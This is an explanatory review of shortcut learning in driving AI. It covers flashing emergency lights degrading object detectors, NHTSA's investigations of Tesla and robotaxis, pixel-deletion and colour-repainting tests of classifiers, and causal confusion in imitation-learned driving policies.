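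Flashing lights lowered the detector's scores more in darkness. The researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away with a phone, once every 15 minutes as the daylight faded. With the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. With the lights off, its scores stayed high throughout. This is consistent with the original investigation, in which most of the Tesla crashes happened after dark, although darkness also makes a stopped vehicle harder for a driver to see. A score of 0.59 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so the detector would still have detected the car with this phone and at this distance.

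The researchers also varied the distance from 3 to 30 metres. Average confidence was highest at about 10 metres. Closer than that, the lamps saturated much of the picture, and further away their glare hid the car. A car at 65 mph covers 30 metres in about a second, which is too little time to stop. To avoid the highway crashes, the cars would have had to detect the parked vehicles from much further away, where a vehicle fills only a tiny part of the frame. The study did not test such distances.

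### How light on the lens becomes a missing car

Feldman and colleagues attribute the effect to lens flare. In their explanation, bright light from the lamp scatters inside the camera's lens, and some of it lands on parts of the sensor that should be recording the car. Pixels that showed white paint a moment earlier now show a red or blue haze, or pure white. At night the car's body reflects little light, so the scattered light makes up a larger share of what the sensor records.

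The detector calculates its score from these pixel values, and the altered values lower it. If the score falls below the detection threshold, the rest of the driving system receives the same output as it would for an empty road. When the lamp goes dark between flashes, the colours and the score return to their original values.

The experiments clearly show that switching the lamp on lowers the score. The evidence that it does so by changing the car's colours is weaker, because it rests mainly on a comparison of two frames in which both the colours and the score changed. The camera's automatic exposure could also change with the flashes, for example by darkening the whole picture each time.

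In two tests of the phone's settings, a slower shutter made the scores less stable, while a higher ISO setting, which amplifies the sensor's signal, made them more stable. Both changes normally brighten a picture, so too much light can't be the whole explanation. Feldman and colleagues report these results without trying to reconcile them. A better test would be to paste the recorded flare onto pictures of the unlit car, adding a little more each time and keeping the exposure fixed.

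Many driving systems use an object tracker, which links detections of the same object from one frame to the next. Feldman and colleagues added three trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, to Faster R-CNN, but the scores dipped just as before. Trackers of this kind connect the boxes they receive and don't search the picture for a car the detector has missed.

Whether these gaps in detection could cause a crash depends on the rest of the system. At 1.3 flashes per second, a full cycle takes about three quarters of a second, so a planner that kept every detected vehicle in memory for one second would bridge the gap. But to prevent false alarms, engineers may also require several detections in a row before the system brakes, and each flash could then restart the count. A lower detection threshold would keep the car detected throughout the flash cycle but cause more false alarms.

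### Cleaning the picture and retraining the detector

An obvious remedy is to remove the flare before the image reaches the detector. Feldman and colleagues tried four published flare-removal methods on YouTube footage of emergency vehicles. These methods had worked well in earlier research, which measured how closely the cleaned image matched one without flare.

The four image-cleaning methods did almost nothing to improve detection. Faster R-CNN's average confidence was 0.63 on the original footage and between 0.44 and 0.59 after cleaning. For YOLOv3, an older version of YOLO used in this part of the study, it was 0.50 before cleaning and between 0.30 and 0.51 after. A picture that looks cleaner to a person may still be unlike anything in the detector's training data. Three of the methods were also too slow, because they needed at least 40 milliseconds per picture and a camera recording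 30 frames per second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds.

The researchers' own fix, Caracetamol, runs two detectors side by side. The original detector receives the original frame, so the system keeps every detection it would have made anyway. A retrained copy receives the frame after a separate network, called a denoiser, has removed the flare. A final step combines their detections.

To retrain the copy, the researchers needed pictures of emergency lights at night. BDD100K, a varied driving dataset of 100,000 labelled images, lacked them, so they made their own. They selected about 27,500 dark images and used a short program to paint a red or blue glow at a random place in each. For a second version, they trained a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learns to convert one kind of picture into another, on about 1,000 images with emergency lights and 1,000 without. They used the network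 that removes flare, rather than the one that adds it, as the denoiser.

They placed the painted glow at random to imitate an attacker who hides a siren in a tree or on the ground. Random placement also guards against a new shortcut. If the glow had always been on a vehicle, the copy could have learned that a glow means a car. The CycleGAN version may lack this protection, because its examples came from videos of real emergency vehicles.

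The table shows the average confidence on the YouTube footage after retraining with the painted glow.

| Detector | Original | Denoiser only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The denoiser alone didn't help any detector. Retraining accounted for nearly all of Faster R-CNN's gain, while YOLOv3 improved substantially only with both retraining and the denoiser. SSD got worse with retraining alone and gained little from the combination, a problem Feldman and colleagues left for later work. Speed was less of an obstacle. On one of the two graphics cards they tested, the denoiser and retrained detector together took 26 milliseconds per image with YOLOv3 and 37 with Faster R-CNN.

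The averages somewhat overstate the improvement in the repaired YOLOv3. All its detections scored above 0.5, compared with 51% before, but only 7% scored above 0.8, compared with 24% before. The repair would therefore help a system with a threshold of 0.5 but harm one with a threshold of 0.8. An engineer could lower the threshold, but would first need to know how many false detections that would let through. Feldman and colleagues report only confidence scores for cars and do not count false detections, so a detector that simply raised all its scores would do just as well on their measure.

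There are other reasons for caution about the gains. Every night image in the retraining set had a glow added, so the copy was never retrained on ordinary night images. Keeping the original detector in the system should compensate for this, but the published scores and speeds appear to be for the denoiser and the copy alone. The YouTube collection also supplied training images for the CycleGAN. Unless the researchers used separate videos for training and testing, which they don't mention, the denoiser may have been trained on some of the test scenes.

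Chai, Mu and Xu (2024), in *TLD*, found a similar gap for ordinary vehicle lamps, with few large public datasets recording whether a vehicle's rear lamps are on. They labelled 152,690 images with the state of brake lights, turn signals and hazard lights. Such labels are needed to compute a detector's worst-group accuracy for vehicles with flashing lights.

### A shortcut or an unfamiliar input

If the detectors' training photographs contained almost no cars behind strong flare, the flashing lights were an unfamiliar input and the low scores were poor guesses. If the photographs did contain flare, but mostly around street lamps and seldom across a car, the detectors could have learned a shortcut, treating flare as evidence that no car was present. They may also have relied on something that merely accompanies cars, such as the dark shadow underneath, which the glare then hid.

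Several results suggest that the detectors fail because the flare is unfamiliar to them. Four detectors of different designs all became unstable. The colour of the lamp made no clear difference, whereas it might have if the detectors had learned to associate red lamps with traffic signals. Retraining Faster R-CNN on images with painted flare helped considerably. Such images are rare in BDD100K, but these detectors were trained on COCO, where the researchers didn't count them.

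The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks, because training on pictures of cars behind flare would also break a correlation between flare and the absence of cars. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who wasn't involved in the study, offered a third explanation when he compared the camera to a person temporarily blinded by the flashes. If the flare had completely hidden the car, retraining couldn't have helped the model detect it, so Faster R-CNN's improvement suggests that most frames still contained enough of the car to detect.

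Researchers could separate the two main explanations by training detectors on three versions of the same street scenes. The first would have no flare, the second would have flare as often on vehicles as elsewhere, and the third would have as much flare as the second but never on a vehicle. They would then test each detector on cars with flashing lights. If flare is only a problem because it is unfamiliar, the detector that has seen it only away from vehicles should do at least as well as the one that has never seen it. If that detector does worse, it has learned the shortcut of treating flare as evidence that no car is present.

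That would show what a detector can learn, but not what the COCO-trained detectors learned. To find that out, someone would have to count how often flare overlaps a car in COCO, then paste identical flare onto pictures of cars, pedestrians and road signs. If detection scores fell by similar amounts for all three, that would suggest the flare is an unfamiliar input. If they fell only for cars, especially while the score for "traffic light" rose, that would suggest a shortcut. Until someone runs these tests, unfamiliar input is the better guess.

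### What this says about the Tesla crashes

Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector and warn that their findings may differ from the technical causes of the crashes. They write on their project page that they "do not know" whether the effect caused the 16 crashes. They note that Teslas combined camera images with data from other sensors, such as radar, and that they can't explain why the radar didn't identify the parked vehicles either. Nassi told WIRED he didn't know whether the weakness still existed.

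The researchers reported their results to NHTSA and the manufacturers. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver assistance systems that hadn't responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in their path. Tesla thanked the researchers but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws. Its reply addresses an attacker using a siren, but not the ordinary police cars that are relevant to the crashes.

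Unlike the researchers, NHTSA had access to information from Tesla. PBS's *U.S. asks Tesla how Autopilot responds to emergency vehicles* described an 11-page letter in which the agency asked how the cars detect flashing lights, flares and reflective vests, and how they deal with low light. In October 2021 NHTSA also asked about software updates meant to help the cars detect emergency lights in the dark, so Tesla had evidently been working on the problem by then.

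However, when NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, its findings were mostly about drivers. It had reviewed 956 crashes and identified 211, including those at first-responder scenes, in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with suitable data. The 16 crashes that prompted the PaniCar study are only about a tenth of the 143 frontal crashes that the agency analysed in detail, so Autopilot also ran into many things without flashing lights. One was a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Virginia in July 2023.

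NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that the system for keeping drivers attentive was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. Tesla had already recalled all of its roughly two million cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers. On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to check whether the recall had worked. Its closing documents don't explain why the software failed to respond to the parked vehicles in time, though more attentive drivers would make such failures less dangerous.

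### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Better driver warnings don't help when a car has no driver. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are edge cases. It asked developers to immediately commit resources to a fix and to present their solutions in meetings by the end of the month.

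Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) noted that the agency named no companies or incidents. Local media had reported that a robotaxi from Alphabet's Waymo partly blocked fire engines on their way to a burning apartment building in Dallas in May. These reports aren't evidence of the PaniCar effect, because a car can detect every vehicle at such a scene and still stop in the wrong place. Many driverless cars, including Waymo's, also carry lidar, which doesn't depend on the colours in a camera image.

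In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed such errors to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, but the filing doesn't give the number of cars that made each. Waymo updated all 3,871 affected vehicles by the end of June, with changes that also improved their response to emergency vehicles in construction zones.

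In November, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported two more recalls. One concerned cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view.

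## Classifiers that rely on colour, image borders and background

Only Tesla can test its cars' network by removing the sky from an owner's video. Researchers can run similar tests on public networks, and several teams have done so using images of traffic lights, road signs and cars. They mostly tested general-purpose networks rather than the software in any car, so their results show what such networks can learn but don't explain a particular incident on the road.

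### Deleting pixels while the network stays confident

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest part of an image that a network needs to reach its answer. They mainly studied Inception v3, a common classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

The search starts with an image that the network classifies with at least 90% confidence. A program masks the pixel that matters least to that confidence, by replacing it with the average value over all images. It then masks the least important of the remaining pixels, and continues until the whole image is blank. Finally, it restores pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one it masked, until the confidence is back at 90%. In the paper's notation, the restored pixels S are a sufficient input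 subset for class c if

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the image with everything outside S masked, f_c is the network's confidence in class c, and τ is the chosen threshold.

An image for Inception v3 has 89,401 pixels, and testing the effect of masking each remaining pixel at every step would take about 4 billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues instead used gradients, as in ordinary training, to estimate which 100 pixels mattered least, and masked those together. This faster search may find a larger subset of pixels than necessary, but the network still classifies every subset it finds with at least 90% confidence.

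On average, 9.1% of an image's pixels were enough to classify it. The share was 1.1% for bearskin hats, 27.7% for trolleybuses and 40% for English foxhounds. These pixels were often not on the object. In a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in one of a giant panda they included bamboo. In pictures of a traffic light and a street sign, they were in the sky. Across 1,000 randomly chosen images, the pixels clustered along the borders, although the object is usually near the middle. The researchers call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in regions where a person would see nothing relevant.

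MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, a summary for general readers, says that the network recognised traffic lights and street signs by their backgrounds, by edges or by patterns in the sky, whatever else the picture showed. This goes beyond the evidence, because the paper it summarises shows example images from these two classes but gives no count of how often the sky alone was enough. Even when a patch of sky is sufficient, it may not be necessary, since the same network might be just as confident given only the lamps.

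The clustering at the borders also depends partly on the search method. The researchers ran both the slow and the fast search on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and only the fast one consistently favoured the edges. Both searches found subsets that people couldn't interpret. One image can contain several sufficient subsets, and the method determines which one the search finds.

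### Why a test set from the same source looks fine

A nearly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence in its prediction could be unreliable. To check this, Carter and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that their search ranked highest in each ImageNet image, blanked out the rest, and trained new networks on the result. These networks scored 71.4% on validation images reduced in the same way, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 given only 5% of each image scored 95.0%, compared with 95.2% on full images. Four people classified 19.2% of such CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

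The researchers conclude that the leftover pixels are statistically valid. The pixels are linked to the label in both the training and test images, so, as with other shortcuts, developers can't tell from the test score whether a network relies on them. To find out, they would need images from a source without the same link, such as a camera pointed at traffic lights with buildings behind them instead of sky.

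This argument is sound, but the retraining experiment supports it less strongly than the scores suggest. Networks trained on a random 10% of ImageNet pixels scored 64.5%. A random tenth of an image has as many pixels as a picture of about 95 by 95, and many of them fall on the object, so a network can score well on a tenth of the pixels without using strange cues. The search also chose pixels that supported the original network's prediction, so the pattern of kept and blanked pixels may have revealed that prediction to the new networks.

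Another result fits this suspicion. One ResNet-18 network classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second one, which differed only in its random starting weights, reached 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues instead interpret this as a sign that the data allow many rules and that each network learns a different one. Both explanations may be partly right.

The networks' mistakes suggest that the problem matters in practice. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them, and lower confidence normally means that more pixels are needed. MIT EECS suggests using the search as a safety check for cars. An engineer would find the smallest subset of pixels that a network classifies as a stop sign, and worry if those pixels showed a tree branch.

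Carter and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a newer design that scored 83.9% on ImageNet, and found an equally meaningless subset. They show this for very few images, so we know that the newer design can behave this way but not how often it does.

### Repainting a car

Deleting pixels shows what a network can do with a mostly blank image. To find out what it relies on in an ordinary street scene, researchers need to change one property and keep the rest the same. This is rarely possible with photographs, because few sets of them show the same car in the same place in different colours.

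Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, built street scenes with image generators. Their program cuts a car out of a real photograph taken from the side. One generator repaints the car, guided by its edges and a text description, and another redraws it from a new angle. The program then sets the car's size and position, and a third generator paints the rest of the scene around it. The researchers made 16 versions of each scene and ran three detectors on them.

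One scene showed a pink coupé in a city under a thundery sky. RetinaNet labelled the car a bus in 15 of the 16 versions and FCOS did so in all 16, while Faster R-CNN never made the mistake. When the researchers made the coupé black, the wrong labels changed to "car". RetinaNet and FCOS also labelled an orange "smart car" on a rainy lawn a truck or a bus every time, while Faster R-CNN made no errors. Changing its colour to black again corrected the label.

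The last generator also redraws the surroundings of the repainted car, so the edit changes more than the colour. But RetinaNet's error persisted across 15 different backgrounds, so the colour is the more likely cause.

It is less certain that the error is a shortcut. A shortcut would require a link between pink and buses in COCO, the set of photographs used to train these detectors, and the researchers didn't count the pink vehicles in it. A pink coupé may simply have been unfamiliar. Other errors in the study were also fragile in ways that a simple colour rule wouldn't predict. FCOS called a purple coupé a suitcase in all 16 versions of one scene, but after a turn of ten degrees it called the same car, still purple, a car in all 16.

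The successor, BEV2EGO, tests colour more broadly. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) placed two cars on a plan of a crossroads and converted the plan into a driver's view. They produced 1,200 scenes with nine images each and tested ten models. Each scene's score is 100% minus the median confidence that the object was a car, so lower is better. The table shows the average score over the ten models for four of the eleven colours.

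| Body type | White | Black | Blue | Pink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupé | 24.4 | 24.2 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| Saloon | 38.1 | 28.4 | 18.0 | 23.9 |
| Sports car | 30.5 | 39.8 | 26.1 | 27.1 |
| Smart car | 32.7 | 28.2 | 24.7 | 33.8 |
| SUV | 25.7 | 21.8 | 18.1 | 18.4 |

Pink was the worst of the eleven colours for smart cars but the third best for coupés, and each of the five body types had a different worst colour. The 2023 error on a pink coupé was therefore not an example of a general weakness on pink cars. Two detectors did make that error, but neither was among the ten models tested in 2024.

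Colour also mattered in combination with occlusion. Faster R-CNN labelled a black sports car as a boat when a green SUV partly hid it near a lake. Either a different colour or less overlap between the cars was enough to correct the label. This kind of error can also occur without a lake in the background, as YOLOv5x6 mistook a partly hidden sports car for a boat on a snowy street.

Detectors that did better on the standard COCO test didn't always do better on the generated scenes. YOLOv5x6 had the highest accuracy on COCO but scored 31.5 on the generated scenes, where lower is better, far worse than the older Faster R-CNN at 11.2. RT-DETR-l, a newer transformer-based detector, scored 17.6. Some of this gap may reflect how the detectors express confidence, because the score penalises a detector that finds every car but assigns each only 70% confidence.

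Boreiko and colleagues compared generated scenes with real photographs only for the effect of one car hiding another. The models ranked similarly on both, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for five models and 0.66 for all ten (1 means an identical order). The researchers had no real photographs to make the same comparison for colour.

### Using a simpler network to find suspicious patches

SCROD tests a colour that a person chose. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) instead used a second network to find the cues. They used A2D2, a set of 41,277 street images from Audi in which every pixel has a label such as "car" or "building". They trained a ResNet-50 network on the deliberately crude task of deciding whether a picture contained a car, and it was right 97.5% of the time. They then treated this network as a black box, looking only at its answers.

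The second network, BagNet, was trained on the same task with the same images. It scores overlapping patches of 17 by 17 pixels independently and averages the results, so the patch scores show which parts of a picture counted as evidence for a car. BagNet's accuracy was 97.0%, close enough to the black box's for BagNet to serve as a stand-in.

The researchers collected the patches with the top 1% of "car" scores and used the pixel labels to remove any that contained part of a car. Many of the remaining patches showed buildings, vegetation or rubbish bins. Sharp edges were also common, such as a kerb in one patch.

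The patches might not affect the black box, because another network may not use the same cues as BagNet. To test this, the researchers copied each patch to 198 positions in the image it came from, one position at a time. The black box then labelled 20% of the images without a car as "car", up from 10%, and BagNet labelled 65%, up from 37%.

Pasting a patch creates artificial edges, which could cause errors by themselves, so the researchers also pasted random patches without cars. These fooled the black box much less often. The suspicious patches had even less effect after the researchers shuffled the pixels in each patch or replaced them with the patch's average colour. Most of the effect therefore came from what the patches showed.

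The position of the patches also mattered: those above street level had almost no effect, while those at the lower left, where oncoming traffic appears, had the largest. The network seems to have learned that certain shapes count as a car if they are where cars usually drive. This is partly because the task is crude. A bin in the oncoming lane is an obstacle, but a network that can only answer "car" or "no car" has no separate label for such obstacles. A detector with more classes might not make the same error.

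The method needs the training images and the model's outputs, but not its weights. A carmaker could use it to check a network bought from a supplier if the supplier shared the training images.

### Road signs in the town and in the country

Image backgrounds carry information about labels. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reported that networks trained on backgrounds with the objects removed could pick the correct class out of nine about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) tested 32 networks and found that the background heavily influenced their predictions. It noted that the networks could be making sensible use of context or exploiting a bias in the data.

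The background can also help a classifier identify road signs, since signs warning of deer stand mostly among trees. For *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated six sets of images of 82 German signs. In three sets, they placed each sign in its most probable surroundings, such as a town for a warning about children. In the other three, they chose the surroundings at random from 70 urban and 70 natural scenes. In each group of three, the camera faced the signs directly in one set, at moderately varied angles in another, and at strongly varied angles in the third. Each set had 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images.

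The generated images are fairly realistic. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on images from an earlier version of the same generator. The network recognised 98.2% of signs in real German photographs, compared with 99.9% for a network trained on real photographs.

For the background study, the researchers trained three networks on each set. They used two explanation methods, Kernel SHAP and GradCAM, to make heatmaps that estimate how much each pixel contributed to a decision, then calculated the share of the total contribution that fell on the sign. The table shows the results for the camera that faced the sign directly. "Typical" means that signs stood in surroundings where they would probably be found.

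| Network | Training backgrounds | Credit on sign, Kernel SHAP | Credit on sign, GradCAM | Accuracy, typical backgrounds | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Random | 0.66 | 0.55 | 99.88% | 99.83% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Typical | 0.63 | 0.59 | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Random | 0.64 | 0.82 | 99.85% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Typical | 0.62 | 0.69 | 99.86% | 99.75% |
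| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.74 | 0.92 | 99.81% | 99.77% |
| ResNet-50 | Typical | 0.73 | 0.90 | 99.83% | 99.74% |

Networks trained with typical backgrounds usually gave more weight to the background. They also did slightly better when the test backgrounds were typical and, in nearly every case, slightly worse when they were random. The networks had therefore learned to use the background, but it hardly affected their answers. Across all camera angles, training on typical backgrounds lowered accuracy on random ones by at most 0.08 percentage points, or about 40 of the 49,200 test images.

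The loss was probably so small because the surroundings give little information about which sign is in the picture, and the sign itself was nearly always legible. At best, the surroundings rule out the signs that belong in the other setting, which still leaves dozens of candidates. The link between sign and surroundings might matter more in fog or snow, conditions that Sielemann and colleagues suggest adding. The averages also understate the effect on signs in unusual places. With random backgrounds, about half the signs still end up in suitable surroundings, so the loss among the others could be roughly twice the average.

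ConvNeXt is a newer design than ResNet-50 but was no less sensitive to the background. Kernel SHAP assigned the background more importance in both ConvNeXt networks than in ResNet-50. With the direct view, typical training backgrounds also shifted the importance scores more in the ConvNeXt networks.

The study also shows that a heatmap can place credit on the background for harmless reasons, although engineers often take this as a sign of a shortcut. When ConvNeXt-Small had to recognise only triangular signs, the share of credit on the sign rose from 0.58 to 0.66, presumably because the network no longer had to pick out a sign's outline against the background to tell triangles from circles. In the *Synset Signset Germany* experiments, motion blur lowered the share from 0.74 to 0.58 in an otherwise unchanged network.

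The two heatmap methods give opposite results for ConvNeXt-Small in the table. Training on typical backgrounds shifted attribution away from the sign in the Kernel SHAP heatmaps, but towards it in the GradCAM ones. Swapping the backgrounds and counting the errors is a more direct test of whether the network relies on the background, and in that test its accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

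## Driving policies that react to the wrong cue

A driving policy is a model that turns camera images and other inputs into steering, braking or a planned path. Its mistakes change what the camera records next, whereas a classifier's mistakes don't affect the next image it receives. A driving policy's inputs also contain traces of earlier actions, which the model is unusually likely to learn as shortcuts.

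### Copying a human driver

Many driving policies learn by imitation. Engineers record a person driving, pair the camera images from each moment with the driver's action, and train a network to predict the action from the images. This is standard supervised training, with a steering angle or braking command as the target instead of a class label. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses Xᵗ for what the policy observes at time t, Aᵗ for the expert's action, and π for the policy, which is a function from Xᵗ to Aᵗ.

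A driver who has begun to brake usually keeps braking for a few seconds. During that time the car is slower, and a dashboard light may be on. The lower speed and the light predict the driver's next action very well, although they are effects of braking. Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

Ordinary testing can't reveal the problem because a human also drove the test recordings, so the traces still match the actions. Once the policy is driving, the traces reflect its own earlier actions, which may not match what a human would do.

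### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with two imagined policies. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up when the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard masked, so it has to learn to brake for the pedestrian ahead. Both would make few errors on recorded driving, but only the second would drive well on the road.

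A hypothetical example shows why a model might rely on the light. In a ten-minute recording at ten frames per second, the driver brakes 20 times, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, or 40 frames out of 6,000, so its accuracy is 99.3%. But it is wrong in every frame of one group, the 20 frames where the driver starts to brake. A car that followed this rule would never brake, because the light only comes on after the car has braked.

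De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on five simpler tasks: MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. A trained program acted as the expert and supplied the demonstrations. For each task, the researchers trained two policies of the same design on the same demonstrations. One received the normal observations, and the other also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a digit in a corner of the game's picture.

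All the policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but the ones with the extra information did worse when they had to act. They needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score as the others, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy that could see the digit predicted the expert's moves more accurately than the policy that couldn't, but played worse.

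De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving study in the video game Grand Theft Auto V as evidence of causal confusion. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it covered only about half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other policy. The collision counts varied widely, and nobody edited the past positions to test whether the policy was copying them, so the result is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't establish it.

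A rival explanation is that a policy's small errors can take the car into situations that the human never got into, where it makes larger errors, and the errors compound. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work attributed the failures to this feedback and not to causal confusion. The 2026 paper describes the problem as unsolved, whatever it is called, and discusses two well-known forms. In the inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied the copycat problem in settings where, unlike in the work of de Haan and colleagues, nobody had added the cue by hand.

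### Letting policies act to find the cause

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two steps. They first divide the observation into n separate factors, and train one network while hiding a random selection of them each time:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

G is a list of n zeros and ones, and multiplying by it (⊙) erases every factor marked with a zero. The network also receives G as input, which identifies the missing factors. It therefore contains 2ⁿ policies, one for each hypothesis about which factors the expert responds to.

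In the second step, the researchers run the network in the game with different choices of G and record the total reward of each run. A linear regression then estimates how much each factor adds to the reward. Policies that receive the previous action as input tend to score badly, so the procedure learns to exclude it. In a second version, the researchers ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

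In MountainCar and the hopping task, a few tens of runs were enough to find the right factors. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the method then matched a policy that had never seen the digit, and in Enduro it clearly improved the score. Asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games. The method also depends on clean factors, and the results got worse when the researchers replaced each of MountainCar's three inputs with a mixture of all three.

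They also checked whether they could have found the causes of the expert's actions from the recordings alone. A common statistical test measures how much information a factor still carries about the action once the previous moment is known. In MountainCar, the previous moment almost completely determines the current one, so every factor carried less than 0.03 bits and the test would have missed even the true causes.

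This is a serious difficulty for a real car, because testing the hypotheses means driving with some policies that don't respond to pedestrians, which is acceptable only in a simulator. De Haan and colleagues validated the remedy only in their simplified tasks.

### Daylight and heavy traffic

Acting breaks the link between the brake light and the pedestrian because the light depends on what the policy does, but it doesn't break links that come from the surroundings. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) built four links of this second kind into the driving simulator CARLA. Their policies learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) rather than by copying a human driver. The policies received short lists of numbers, such as brightness and the positions of other vehicles, instead of camera images.

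The table shows the test scores after the researchers changed each link. A score of 1 equals the reward that the standard method, soft actor-critic, earned under the training conditions.

| Task | During training | In the changed test | Standard method | Ding and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | The reverse | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | The other car always speeds up | It always slows down to block | 0.13 | 1.02 |
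| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | They cross on red | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | The reverse | 0.63 | 1.03 |

Brightness is the clearest case, because daylight doesn't affect how a car should steer around others. The standard policy was trained in heavy traffic and in the evening, but never in both at once, and its reward fell by almost half when the two were combined. The low score in the Behavior task is harder to interpret because the other car never slowed down during training, so the policy may have failed because the manoeuvre was unfamiliar.

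The proposed method creates the missing combinations. It takes a recorded moment and replaces one of its numbers with the value from another moment that differs as much as possible in that number and as little as possible in the rest. This can produce an evening with heavy traffic. A second network predicts what would happen next, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and altered moments. Under the original conditions, the policy still scored between 0.92 and 1.06. Two methods that added random noise to the inputs scored only 0.54 and 0.55 in the changed Brightness test, because noise doesn't create missing combinations such as a busy evening road.

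Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a swap can also break a real link. Performance fell once more than about 80% of the training data was altered. Applying the method to camera images would be much harder, because brightness is a single number in these tasks but affects every pixel in a photograph.

### Why a low error on recorded routes says little

Researchers often test a planner, a driving policy that outputs a path, without letting it drive. They show it a recorded scene and measure the distance between its planned positions and the human driver's actual positions over the next three seconds. The average distance is the L2 error. This method is called open-loop testing because the plan never affects the camera images that follow.

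In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined this test on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, with no camera input, using only the car's speed, acceleration and heading and a navigation command. They compared it with two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that continues at the current speed.

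| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion as input | L2 error | Collisions | Plans that hit the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

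A planner that can't see the road therefore matches the best ones on the two usual measures, mainly because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually right. The measure in the last column, which Li and colleagues added, separates the planners somewhat better.

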